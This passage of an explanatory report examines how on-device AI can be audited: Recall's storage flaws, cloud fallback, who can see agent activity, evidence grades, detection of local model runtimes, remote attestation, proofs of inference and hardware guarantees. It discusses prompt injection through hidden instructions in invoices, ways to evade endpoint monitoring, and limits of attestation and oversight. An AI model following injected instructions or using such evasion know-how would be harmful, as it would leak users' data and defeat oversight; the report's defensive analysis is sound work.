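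Critics accepted that the data stayed on the device but objected to how Recall stored it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that Recall kept the extracted text in an ordinary database that was readable whenever the user was signed in. Disk encryption protected it from someone who stole a switched-off laptop, but not from malware running in the user's session. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool called TotalRecall that copied and searched the database automatically. An attacker could now collect months of passwords and private messages at once, instead of waiting for each one to appear.

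Recall also bypassed the permissions that apps and websites relied on. A bank can log a customer out after ten minutes, and a messaging app can delete a message after a day, but a screenshot still shows the account or message afterwards. The other person in a chat could not refuse to have their messages captured.

In June 2024 Microsoft made Recall optional, then pulled it from the launch. That September it described a new design. Recall now encrypts the pictures and text with keys that the PC's security chip protects, and processes them in an enclave, an area of memory isolated from the rest of Windows. To open Recall, users must confirm their identity with Windows Hello, for instance by face or fingerprint. They can exclude apps and websites, set how long Recall keeps its pictures, or uninstall it. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers.

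Microsoft released this version in April 2025. It is off by default on managed work PCs. An administrator can make it available but can't turn on picture saving for an employee. Without that limit, an employer might have used it to watch staff.

The redesign fixed the worst fault, but some weaknesses remain. When Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024, the filter missed a card number typed into Notepad. In April 2026 Hagenah released a second tool, which waited for the user to open Recall and then took the data from the less protected program that displays it, without attacking the encrypted store. Microsoft didn't regard this as a breach of its security boundary. Microsoft has a point, because malware in a user's session can do a lot of damage anyway, but few other programs expose such a complete history. AISeal may face the same difficulty, since its answers also have to leave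 the vault to be useful.

Some app makers have started to block screen capture themselves. In May 2025 Signal began marking its Windows app as copy-protected, so that Recall saved a blank rectangle instead of the chat. In November 2026, after the Reuters tests, Signal introduced screenshot blocks against AI agents and turned them on by default. Bot Mutiny reports that, by Signal's own account, these protections vary by platform and remain incomplete. They may not stop agents from reading messages through notifications, and blocking screen capture can also interfere with the screen readers that blind people use. App makers have to use such a blunt method because the operating system doesn't let them block agents from reading a message while still showing it to the user.

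### When a task leaves the device

Storing a database on the device does little to protect its contents if cloud fallback sends them to a server. Fallback happens when the local model can't handle a task, often because a document is too long or the reasoning too difficult. A two-line note may stay on the laptop while a sixty-page contract goes to a data centre, so the documents that leave can be the ones a company most wants to keep on the device.

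A feature's developer usually decides when it sends requests to the cloud. Apple decides which requests from its own features go to Private Cloud Compute, and app makers decide for their apps. Google's Firebase toolkit, for example, offers developers four settings, from using only the on-device model to using only the cloud. Cost used to be a reason to keep requests on the device. But small developers (those with fewer than 2 million App Store downloads) can now use Apple's models on Private Cloud Compute without paying for the service, according to Apple Must's *Apple introduces new AI APIs and smart tools to boost app development*.

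Users get uneven notice when their data leaves the device. Apple's features can move a request to Private Cloud Compute without asking each time, although the owner can later export a report of recent requests sent there. When Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in 2024, Siri asked before sending anything to OpenAI, but Apple later let users turn the question off. Apple's review rules require other apps to get explicit permission before they share personal data with a third party's AI. An app may ask only once, during setup, and the user may have forgotten six months later, when the local model fails on a contract and the app sends it to the third party. The rule also covers only third parties, so an app that uses Apple's own servers seems to fall outside it.

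Some products let users forbid fallback to a server. Samsung's phones have a setting that restricts AI features to processing on the device, which disables those that need a server. A downloaded model in an open runtime has no fallback unless somebody adds one.

An administrator can use a management setting, where the vendor provides one, or restrict network access. Apple lets organisations block the ChatGPT integration and require dictation and translation to stay on the device. At the network level, an administrator can stop a runtime from connecting to anything, or use a container such as Microsoft's to limit an agent to approved addresses. For the invoice agent, the only approved address could be the company's mail server.

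Network rules work less well for an ordinary app, which may use the same servers for cloud AI as for signing in and saving files. Blocking those servers would break the app, and allowing them would let prompts through in encrypted traffic that looks like the app's other traffic. The administrator therefore needs a setting from the app's maker that makes the task fail when the local model can't do it. Disconnecting a laptop and trying the feature is a useful first test, but it only shows that the feature can work locally. The app may still send the next contract to a server once the connection returns.

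## What can each party see?

Disconnecting a laptop from the network can show that an invoice agent works offline, but not what the agent did last Tuesday. That requires evidence from the day, such as a transcript, a mail server's record or a copy of the disk. Often someone other than the person who wants the evidence holds it, and sometimes nobody has kept any.

The table covers the invoice agent, which runs on a managed work laptop and uses an open-weight model the company downloaded. "By default" means a party can look without asking anyone. "Consent or order" means someone else has to agree or be compelled by law. "Not visible" means the party has no routine source of evidence and doesn't know which devices to ask about.

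| Party | Model release: what are the weights, and what can they do? | Model execution: which model ran? | Tool access: what did the agent do? | Data access: what did it read and keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | By default | By default | By default, if the agent shows or logs it | By default, if the agent shows or logs it |
| Administrator | By default | By default, with monitoring software | By default, with monitoring software | File names by default; contents with consent or order |
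| Platform vendor | By default | Consent or order | Consent or order | Consent or order |
| Agent maker | By default | By default, if the agent sends usage reports | By default, if the agent sends usage reports | By default, if the agent sends usage reports |
| Model developer | By default, including training data | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Model hub | By default | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
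| Outside researcher | By default | Consent | Consent | Consent |
| Regulator | Weights by default; training data by order | Consent or order | Consent or order | Consent or order |

The developer knows more about the weights than anyone else but can't tell whether this laptop runs them. The hub may know that someone at the company downloaded the file, but not whether anyone loaded it.

The agent maker can see much more, because it can make its program send reports back even when the model runs locally. A buyer who checks only where inference happens could overlook the outside party that sees the most.

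The administrator sees less than many employees probably assume. Monitoring software can report which tools an agent used and which files it opened, but the administrator may need a legal reason and a way past encryption to read the contents. For example, managing a PC doesn't give an administrator access to its user's Recall store.

A regulator's order only works if there is something to hand over. No order can recover a log that nobody kept.

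### The same questions on a phone and a home PC

| | Locked-down personal phone, built-in model | Managed laptop, downloaded model | Unmanaged PC, downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user or a researcher examine the weights? | Not visible | By default | By default |
| Can the platform vendor tell which model runs? | By default, since it supplies the model | Consent or order | Consent or order |
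| Can an employer see what the agent did? | Not visible | By default, with monitoring software | Not visible |
| Can the user find everything the system keeps? | Only what the vendor's software shows | By default, unless the administrator restricts it | By default, with some technical skill |
| Whom could a regulator ask? | The platform vendor | The employer | The owner, if the regulator can identify them |

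On the phone, the vendor knows the exact model version, but the owner can't open the model file or look inside a vault such as the one Google is building. On the home PC, the owner can inspect everything and nobody else routinely sees anything. The managed laptop is the easiest of the three to audit, because its weights can be inspected and someone has both the means and a reason to collect records.

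### Four grades of evidence

Being able to see something doesn't make it good evidence. Suppose a company says that its invoice agent emails only the finance manager. It might point to a sentence in the agent maker's privacy policy, or to a rule in the mediator's code that blocks other recipients. It might produce Tuesday's log, in which the only email went to the finance manager. Or it might hire someone to hide instructions in invoices in many different ways, check the mail server for emails to anyone else, and repeat the test after the next update.

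*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) turns these differences into grades. E1 is a policy statement, E2 is a specific design or inspectable code, and E3 is a record of an actual run or a completed evaluation of limited scope. E4 requires tests of cases that should fail, a report of the tests' coverage and the results' uncertainty, and repeat testing after changes.

The grade depends on what the evidence demonstrates, not on whether it is public. A published log format is still E2 if nobody has collected a log in that format. Apple's research environment for Private Cloud Compute is also E2 until someone runs an experiment in it. Reading public code doesn't show whether a particular device runs that code. Remote attestation tries to solve this problem.

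### What public documents establish about four products

Chung and Badhe applied their method to Apple's Foundation Models framework, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Android's AICore with Gemini Nano, and Microsoft's Recall. They used only public documents and ran no tests on devices. Both work for Google, which makes one of the four systems.

They first defined what each feature includes: its version, the data it draws on, what it stores, the tools it can call and the places it sends data. This prevents a vendor from citing a model's isolation as proof that the whole assistant is private. For example, AICore may discard each request while the app that sent it keeps a copy.

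They then scored each feature on five aspects of privacy. Level 0 required positive evidence that a control was missing. Level 1 required only a broad policy or setting, level 2 a control designed for the feature, and level 3 an enforced control backed by tests, including tests after updates. If the documents left an important point open, the score was "undetermined".

| | Limits on data used | Limits on mixing contexts and drawing inferences | Memory and retention | Tools and fallback | Accountability and changes |
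|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

The scores under data use are all 1 because the limits are coarse. The documents on Recall describe filters for apps and websites but no limit tied to a task, such as restricting a search to what a meeting summary needs.

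Systems with the same score can also differ greatly. AICore and Private Cloud Compute each scored 2 for retention because their documents specify that they don't keep requests. Recall also scored 2 because its documents list what it keeps and for how long, even though it can store months of screenshots.

Tools and fallback were undetermined in all four cases, mostly because the documents didn't specify who is notified, and when, if a feature calls a tool or sends data elsewhere. For Recall, the unresolved point was notice of its requests for information about web pages. A vendor could close this gap in the documents by publishing what triggers a notice, who receives it, where the data goes and what kind of data it is. Confirming that the notices arrive would require a record from a device. For Foundation Models and AICore, the documents also didn't establish who is accountable for the feature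 or how a user could challenge a change to it.

One of the two authors and a Google colleague scored all 20 cells separately and agreed on 19. Agreement was easier because 12 of the cells were in columns where all four products got the same result, and because the colleague used the author's guide and list of sources. They disagreed about accountability for Google's own AICore, which the author scored 1 and the colleague marked undetermined. The final result was undetermined.

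Google's system therefore didn't come out ahead, and the scores show no obvious favouritism. But the authors also chose the cases, and they left out Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to Apple's cloud system. The Foundation Models row covers the text-only version from 2025, not the choice of cloud models Apple added in 2026.

The scores are more useful as a list of missing evidence than as a ranking, because a vendor could raise its score by documenting a product more fully without changing it. A well-protected but badly documented product would stay undetermined.

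### Renting a model and running one

A firm that uses a cloud model has different blind spots from one that runs its own. In *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, Lim (2026) takes an invented but realistic national payments operator that rents a model to help sort disputed transactions, and audits its access to four layers. The table's right-hand column applies the same questions to a firm that runs open weights on its own laptops.

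| Layer | Lim's operator, renting a model | A firm running open weights on its laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial: its own cases, but not the model's training data | Partial, for the same reason |
| Model | None: it can't inspect or repair the weights, and the vendor may change them | Full access to the weights, and control over the version |
| Infrastructure | Partial: the contract limits where data is stored, but the vendor runs the servers | Full: the firm owns the machines |
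| Interaction | Partial: it may log prompts, outputs and tool calls, but not the model's internal workings | Potentially full, but only if it sets up logging |

The second firm has more access in almost every row but may have worse evidence. The operator can send all its requests through one gateway and log them. The second firm may have 500 laptops, some with transcripts in a folder and others with no records. Lim treats access and control separately because an organisation can own the whole system without supervising it.

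If a rented model recommends releasing a fraudulent payment, the operator can look up the prompt but may not be able to tell whether the vendor had changed the model that week. A firm with its own weights can load the same file again, but it also needs the original prompt to test what went wrong.

### What an employer can detect

Companies have mostly monitored staff use of AI by watching the network. If a worker pastes a contract into a cloud chatbot, the request crosses the company's network, and security software there can recognise the destination and sometimes inspect or block the content. A local model receives the same contract through the laptop's memory, so no request leaves the machine. The engineer Jayachander Reddy Kandakatla writes in a guest post for VentureBeat that this can look like "nothing happened" to a network monitor.

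The network may still carry traces of what came before and after, such as a download of several gigabytes from a model hub, or the email with the finished summary. For everything in between, an employer needs software on the laptop itself. Kandakatla suggests looking for several signs:

- model files in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, that are larger than two gigabytes;
- running programs such as llama.cpp or Ollama;
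- a program accepting requests on port 11434, the local network address number that Ollama uses by default;
- heavy use of the graphics or AI processor by unapproved software, especially while the laptop is offline.

None of these signs is conclusive. A worker can easily rename a file, choose a smaller model or change the port, and video editing also keeps a graphics processor busy. When the internet-scanning company Censys looked for Ollama servers open to the internet, over a quarter weren't using the default port. Together, the signs should reveal ordinary use fairly well and deliberate concealment much less well. They can also show that a model ran without revealing what the worker asked it.

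A forensic examination of the disk can also reveal the questions. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed and used Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux machines, then examined the disks and memory. He recovered prompt histories in readable text and detailed records of which models had run. An employee who chose a local model to avoid leaving traces could therefore still have left a record of what they asked.

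The traces vary by program. Ollama and LM Studio keep much of their data in predictable folders under the user's profile. llama.cpp has no standard location, so an examiner has to search for its data. Murtuza assumes that the examiner has legal authority to copy the disk, and that the user hasn't encrypted the whole disk, shredded files or run everything from a removable system, though a careful insider might do any of these.

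### How many local systems can an outsider count?

Outsiders can detect some local systems by scanning the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to other machines and, if no firewall blocks access, to anyone on the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelOne and Censys, counted 175,108 openly reachable Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days (covered in The Hacker News, January 2026).

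The scanners saw 36% of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Other counts vary widely with the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on a single day in September, or about 10,600 after removing those that looked like decoys set up to attract attackers. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 in February. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (2026) found over 25,000 in April using the device search engine Shodan. A Cisco Talos search seven months earlier had found 1,139, though some of the increase probably came from better detection.

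These figures are good evidence that thousands of people have left a model open to strangers. Censys sent two short questions to each of the 10,600 hosts in its data, and about 1,500 answered at least one. In SentinelOne's data, 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calls. That is worrying, although it doesn't show that anyone had connected a mailbox or a folder to those hosts.

The scans provide little evidence of how many people run models privately. They never detect a laptop with Ollama's default settings, or one behind an ordinary home router or office firewall unless someone opens a path through it. The hosts they do detect are unusual in being exposed, and nearly a third of SentinelOne's were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. The share of users who expose their server is unknown, so nobody can use the count of 175,108 exposed hosts to estimate how many others there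 are.

Even a visible server may have no identifiable owner. SentinelOne couldn't classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of its results, depending on the method. An outside investigator may find the internet address of a server on a home connection but have no legal power to learn whose it is.

### What outside researchers can test

With open weights, researchers can try as many prompts as they like, examine the model's internal calculations, and retrain it to see whether its safeguards hold. Others can repeat the work on the same file. Open weights are unusually efficient to audit because a flaw that one laboratory finds is present in every unaltered copy. But nobody can tell from such an audit which tools a particular company has connected to the model, or whether its laptops run a compressed version.

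A model built into a phone is harder to study. A researcher can buy the phone and send prompts through an app, but has to work within the vendor's quotas and filters. The researcher also can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, and the vendor may replace the model during the study.

Researchers can still learn a good deal from outside. Chung and Badhe describe a test that requires no access to the weights, though they haven't run it. It checks an assistant that prepares its user for a meeting. The tester puts one made-up code phrase in files the assistant may use and another in personal mail it may not use. If the forbidden phrase appears in the assistant's output, the control has failed. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive until the tester establishes what the assistant could have reached and repeats the test after updates.

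A researcher might have to break the vendor's encryption to look at the sealed weights. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and an existing one covers good-faith research into security flaws. In 2024, researchers and others asked for a similar exemption for work on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI.

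The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing a proposed exemption for AI security research. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from terms of service and suspended accounts, and that using a prompt to get past a model's safeguards probably doesn't count as breaking a digital lock. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency, supported an exemption and thought that some such prompts could count, for instance if they made a model reveal its hidden instructions. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

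In its decision, the Office didn't consider the hardest case for local AI, where someone wants to decrypt the model in a phone they own. The evidence before it concerned cloud services such as ChatGPT, and the applicants offered no examples of research on phones or operating systems. The Office noted that researchers already favoured Meta's downloadable models because they could test them without risking an account. Someone decrypting a model seems to face a greater legal risk than someone typing prompts, because encryption resembles a lock far more than a trained refusal does. The person decrypting the model might rely on the security exemption to look for a security flaw, but that would be harder if they were looking for bias. No exemption would cancel the vendor's contract terms, such as Google's ban on extracting Gemini Nano's weights.

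In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office said in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh. That would keep the security exemption in force until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7 to submit their first evidence, and research on built-in models would fill the gap the Office identified in the previous round.

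### The privacy cost of logs

A log detailed enough to show what the invoice agent did on Tuesday contains the invoices, the summary and perhaps a supplier's bank details, so it needs as much protection as the folder the agent read. Murtuza warns that recovered prompts can include medical or financial matters that the user believed were private, and that an examiner may come across them while searching under a warrant for an unrelated offence. Chung and Badhe mention other people at risk, including abuse survivors who share a device and journalists whom a court could compel to open a local index.

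One way to reduce this drawback is to log actions without their contents. For the invoice agent, an entry could give the time, the model file's hash, the tool, the recipient and the number of files opened. Someone reading the log could then tell that the agent had emailed a stranger, but not that it had got a total wrong.

Chung and Badhe propose something similar for comparing many managed devices before and after an update. Each device would report events such as a tool call or a notice to the user, but not the messages or screenshots. The system would replace each recipient's name with a code computed from a secret key, which would normally change between comparison periods so that analysts couldn't follow one person indefinitely. Analysts could see that agents had started contacting a new recipient after the update, and check whether users had received a notice. The system would hide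 results from very small groups, where a few details might identify someone. It would report a device that sends no data as missing rather than safe. Chung and Badhe haven't collected any events this way, so nobody knows how many real problems it would catch.

Where the log is stored matters as much as what it contains. A transcript that stays on the worker's laptop is fairly private but weak evidence in a dispute with that worker, who can alter it. If the agent immediately copies everything to the administrator, the evidence is stronger, but the employer gets a running account of the worker's day. A company could keep the full transcript on the laptop for a few weeks and send the administrator only the list of actions and a hash of each day's transcript. The administrator could then detect any later edit, but couldn't use the hash to recover a transcript the worker had deleted.

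## Can a device prove to an outsider what it is running?

Whoever controls a laptop can edit its logs or replace the program that writes them. A record that the tested model handled Tuesday's invoices is therefore only as trustworthy as the machine that produced it. Remote attestation provides stronger evidence, a report signed by the laptop's hardware. An outsider still has to trust that hardware, and learns only about the software it measured.

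### Remote attestation, step by step

Suppose the company keeps the invoice agent's mail password on a server and wants to release it only to laptops running approved software. In the *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the laptop is the attester, which produces evidence about itself. The password server is the relying party, which decides whether to trust the laptop. A verifier evaluates the evidence for the server.

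The evidence depends on hashes and digital signatures. A file's hash almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.

1. *Measurement.* As the laptop starts, each program in the start-up sequence hashes the next one before running it. A protected chip stores these hashes, which are called measurements.
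2. *Challenge.* The verifier sends the laptop a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
3. *Signature.* The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together, with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. *Check.* The verifier uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and that the report contains the nonce it has just sent.
5. *Comparison.* The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
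6. *Release.* If they match, the server sends the mail password.

The nonce stops a worker from saving a good report, changing the software, and then replaying the old report. The IETF's draft standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (May 2026) describes two ways to handle the nonce. The password server can create it, or the verifier can send the server the nonce it found in the evidence for the server to check.

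### What a match proves

If every step succeeds, the server has confirmation that a genuine chip signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, and that the measurements match the approved values. This is strong evidence of which software the laptop loaded, but much weaker evidence of what the agent will do.

A matching hash shows that a file is the approved one, not that the model will behave safely. The approved model could still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. The worker could also put a forged invoice in the folder, or bypass the approved model by copying the folder to a home PC, summarising it there with a different model and pasting the result into an email.

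The measurements may not include the model. Start-up measurements typically cover the firmware and operating system but, like an allow-list of programs, miss the weights that a runtime loads later. To include the weights, the company needs an approved runtime that hashes the weights file and adds the hash to the report before loading the model.

Software can also change after a laptop has passed the check. In its September 2026 guidance on AI that runs on customers' own machines, Microsoft treats access to a password or key as temporary. A machine can renew its access only while new evidence shows that it still matches what the verifier approved. The invoice agent might have to pass the check again every hour to keep its access to the mailbox. A laptop on a plane can't contact the verifier, so it has to check itself. Microsoft wants it to postpone risky operations if its hardware can't supply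 acceptable evidence.

### Why the files need their own records

A laptop can pass attestation and still load a model that a stranger has retrained to leak bank details. Genuine weights can also run on a laptop whose operating system an attacker controls. Microsoft therefore wants the verifier to require both attestation, which covers the platform, and provenance records, which cover the files loaded onto it. These files include the weights, tool descriptions, agent definitions and search indexes, because all of them influence the model's behaviour.

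The simplest provenance record is a signature on the model file. If Alibaba signs the weights of a Qwen model, anyone with Alibaba's public key can check that the file came from Alibaba and that nobody has altered it since. But most laptops need a compressed copy, and the original signature won't verify on that copy. A fuller record, signed by whoever compressed the model, would give the hash of the original weights, the program and settings used to compress them, and the hash of the result.

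That signature still wouldn't show that the person's computer was free of malware when it made the file. Microsoft treats that computer as another system that needs attestation, and follows the chain back until it reaches hardware the verifier accepts. Few of the volunteers who compress models and upload them to hubs are likely to meet that standard. A company that wants this assurance would probably do better to download the original weights and compress them itself, on a machine it has already approved.

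Provenance records also can't show that software is safe, even when its publisher is who they claim to be. The unofficial email server that began secretly copying messages in its sixteenth version would have passed a signature check, because its usual developer released the update. Microsoft similarly notes that a signature can show where a document came from, but not that an AI system can safely read it. The records may be more useful after something goes wrong, when investigators need to work out which model acted on which data, in which runtime and under which policy.

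### Apple's servers and their public log

The best-known working system of this kind, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, runs in data centres. Apple's devices check the servers' software before sending them harder AI requests, so the company's server has to prove to the user's device what it is running.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the design, describes an append-only log in which Apple publishes the measurements of all the code that runs on the servers. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log can read it. According to Apple's support pages, if the phone finds inconsistencies in the log, it doesn't send the request and shows an alert.

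Apple also promises to publish each software image, a copy of everything the server runs, within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. Researchers can then compare the image with the logged measurements and look for flaws or hidden logging. This makes it much harder for Apple to run secret software on these servers, but researchers may still find a problem only after the software has handled people's requests.

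MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes a bug in Apple's server software that could have let an attacker with a privileged position on the network obtain sensitive information. Before Apple fixed the bug, a phone checking the log would have accepted the flawed release because it was genuine Apple software.

Attestation also provides little evidence of whether someone has tampered with the server itself, so Apple adds physical checks. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server and switching on a tamper sensor. It then checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors. Ernst & Young audits Apple's controls for preparing and protecting the servers, in reports such as the one Apple (2026) published for the year to April. Apple notes that the auditor offers no assurance about the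 AI services themselves.

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, whose servers contain Nvidia, Intel and Google chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only, cryptographically verifiable, public-style ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the chip or key on which the rest of the evidence depends. Apple still approves all the software, and planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

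Much of this would be hard to repeat on office laptops. Apple's servers run a small set of programs that Apple chooses, without the remote access tools that administrators normally use. A laptop may have hundreds of programs and drivers, which change every week. A company could keep a list of approved measurements for its own standard laptop, but an outsider trying to judge any laptop would need to recognise an enormous number of harmless combinations of software.

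### Attested agents on Arm devices

On a laptop or phone, it is more practical to attest only the part that runs the agent. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, an extension to the processor designs used in most phones. The extension divides the device's memory so that the operating system can't read certain virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. Android's AISeal vault has a similar purpose, but it relies on a hypervisor to block Android's access.

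AgenTEE puts the agent, the model's runtime and any outside apps into separate realms. Each realm starts from a public software image that contains no secrets, then sends a signed attestation report to the company that supplies its component. After checking the report, the company sends the confidential part, such as the model's weights or the agent's instructions. The realms also check each other before they exchange data through memory that the operating system can't read.

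Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models, and measured the median time over nine queries. AgenTEE added less than 5.15% to the total time compared with running the same parts as ordinary programs. With Llama 3.2 1B, for example, a chatbot query took about 290 seconds instead of 278.

Nearly five minutes is too long to wait for a chatbot, but those times come from a cheap prototype board. No commercial hardware with Arm's extension was available, so the researchers used an imitation of it. The prototype also ran the models without a graphics or AI processor, which most useful local models need for speed. The result suggests that isolation itself adds little overhead, but it can't be used to predict the overhead on a finished phone running a much larger model.

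The design protects suppliers more than it protects outsiders from a misbehaving agent. It keeps a company's model and prompts secret from the operating system on the user's own device, and lets the company check that its software is running unmodified. But the design doesn't prevent prompt injection, so the agent still needs a mediator. It would also add another barrier for researchers who want to examine the model.

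### Proving the computation itself

Attestation shows which software was present, and an outsider concludes from this that the software produced a particular answer. A cryptographic proof of inference can show directly that a model with specific weights produced a given output from a given prompt. The model's operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the operator to one set of weights. With each answer, the operator supplies a proof that anyone can check without having the weights or trusting the operator's hardware.

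The difficulty is the amount of computation a proof requires. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model that could fit on a powerful laptop, in 92.5 seconds on one high-end Nvidia graphics card. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without one. At public prices for rented hardware, the proof cost 6.4 cents. It took up 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it took about 19 seconds on one processor core.

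Such proofs used to take far longer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an older system called zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. Solberg estimates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable for each parameter and token.

A few cents would be easy to justify for a disputed payment, but the computer is harder to provide. Sable used up to 188 gigabytes of ordinary memory in addition to the graphics card, more than a top MacBook Pro can hold. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that, without a graphics card, a processor running 32 threads took 104 seconds to prove an inference by GPT-2 Small over 16 tokens, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. Both models date from 2019 and are tiny by current standards.

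Sable's proofs also apply to a modified model. Ordinary inference involves rounding that can differ slightly between machines, and a small difference can change a word and everything after it, so Solberg replaced these calculations with exact whole-number arithmetic. As a result, the modified Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in one test. Two newer Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the change may not matter much in practice. But an auditor cannot use a proof for the modified model to verify anything about the file someone ran in llama.cpp.

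Sable's proofs reveal more than the truth of the claim, so they are not zero-knowledge. If an operator kept reusing the same private weights, the proofs would leak them after about 20,000 answers. Solberg therefore recommends the current system for open-weight models and for auditors who can handle large proofs. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 18.8 megabytes. According to Solberg, its default setting checks a single token, while an optional one checks every token of a reply less strictly. It doesn't check random sampling, and a truncated reply still passes as a shorter one.

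*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a lighter method, which commits to all the values in a calculation and then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, with a proof of roughly 3.4 megabytes. Revealing one path is a spot check, so it takes less computation than Sable's proof but provides a different kind of evidence.

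If the model is open-weight, an auditor who has the prompt and the weights could run it again. This would cost far less than a proof, although rounding differences might change the answer. Neither method would show that the worker hadn't queried another model first. For the invoice agent, the main worry is an email to the wrong person, so the money would be better spent on a mediator and a reliable record from the mail server.

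### Building the checks into AI chips

Some researchers want AI chips to report on their use, or even to block certain uses. The most developed proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip.

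The guarantee processor could produce signed statements about what the AI chip had done, for example that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact amount of computation or the model. It could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner, or by a group of governments that had to agree on every change. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived.

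The proposal was written with international agreements between governments in mind, and most of its functions don't fit a laptop running a downloaded model.

| Function | What the guarantee processor would do | Use on a laptop with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Confirm roughly where the chip is | Little, since people carry laptops around |
| Training limit | Measure the computation used to train a model | Little, since someone else has already trained the model |
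| Verified evaluation | Show a model's test results without revealing the model | More useful before release |
| Controlled deployment | Allow a model to run only on approved chips, with its safeguards in place | None for weights that are already public |
| Operating licence | Stop certain computations unless someone renews the licence | Possible, but it would give an outsider power over the owner's machine |

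A guarantee processor could not reliably detect misuse, because the same computation can serve good and bad purposes. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for security holes, which someone may do to repair them or to exploit them. Likewise, a chip can't determine whether an email containing bank details is going to an accountant or a thief.

### Why the plans focus on data centres

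Training a leading model takes many powerful chips, and a fairly small group of companies owns most of them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think governments could register those chips using the makers' records, inspect the buildings that house them and perhaps recall some of the chips to add the new hardware. They doubt that anyone will ever train a very powerful model, by the standards of its time, across large numbers of home computers.

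They would probably exempt consumer graphics chips, even though the best gaming chips are not much less powerful for AI than those in data centres. Companies and governments would have trouble secretly buying enough of them. Individuals could still use a few to run or retrain models, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to pose little danger, because the secure hardware would prevent individuals from getting the most powerful models' weights.

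Open-weight releases undermine that last argument, because developers keep publishing models that are not far behind the best closed ones. The exemption may still be sensible, but a scheme that exempts consumer chips can't govern what people do with models they have already downloaded.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspectors would face a major problem if people could pool gaming chips for a large training run, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled computers. Extending the checks to those chips to prevent this could cause serious privacy problems.

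### Could the checks reach phones and laptops?

Many phones and PCs already contain hardware that can sign an attestation report, so the simplest form of attestation doesn't require new chips. Whether the outsider has something the owner wants matters more than the hardware. The IETF's standard gives the example of a healthcare system that refuses to send medical records to a computer in an unknown state. A bank could likewise refuse to process payments, and a model developer could withhold the key to an encrypted model. An employer can require attestation on its own laptops. But someone who runs a downloaded model offline on a home PC needs nothing from any of them and can ignore a request for a report.

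Controlled deployment is the FlexHEG function that could change this most. A developer could let people run a closed model on their own devices without giving them a usable copy of the weights, much as AgenTEE does. Device owners would get more privacy than in the cloud, and the developer would keep the model's safeguards in place. This would be a good alternative to publishing the weights of a dangerous model, if the hardware stayed secure. Controlled deployment wouldn't restrict any model whose weights were already public.

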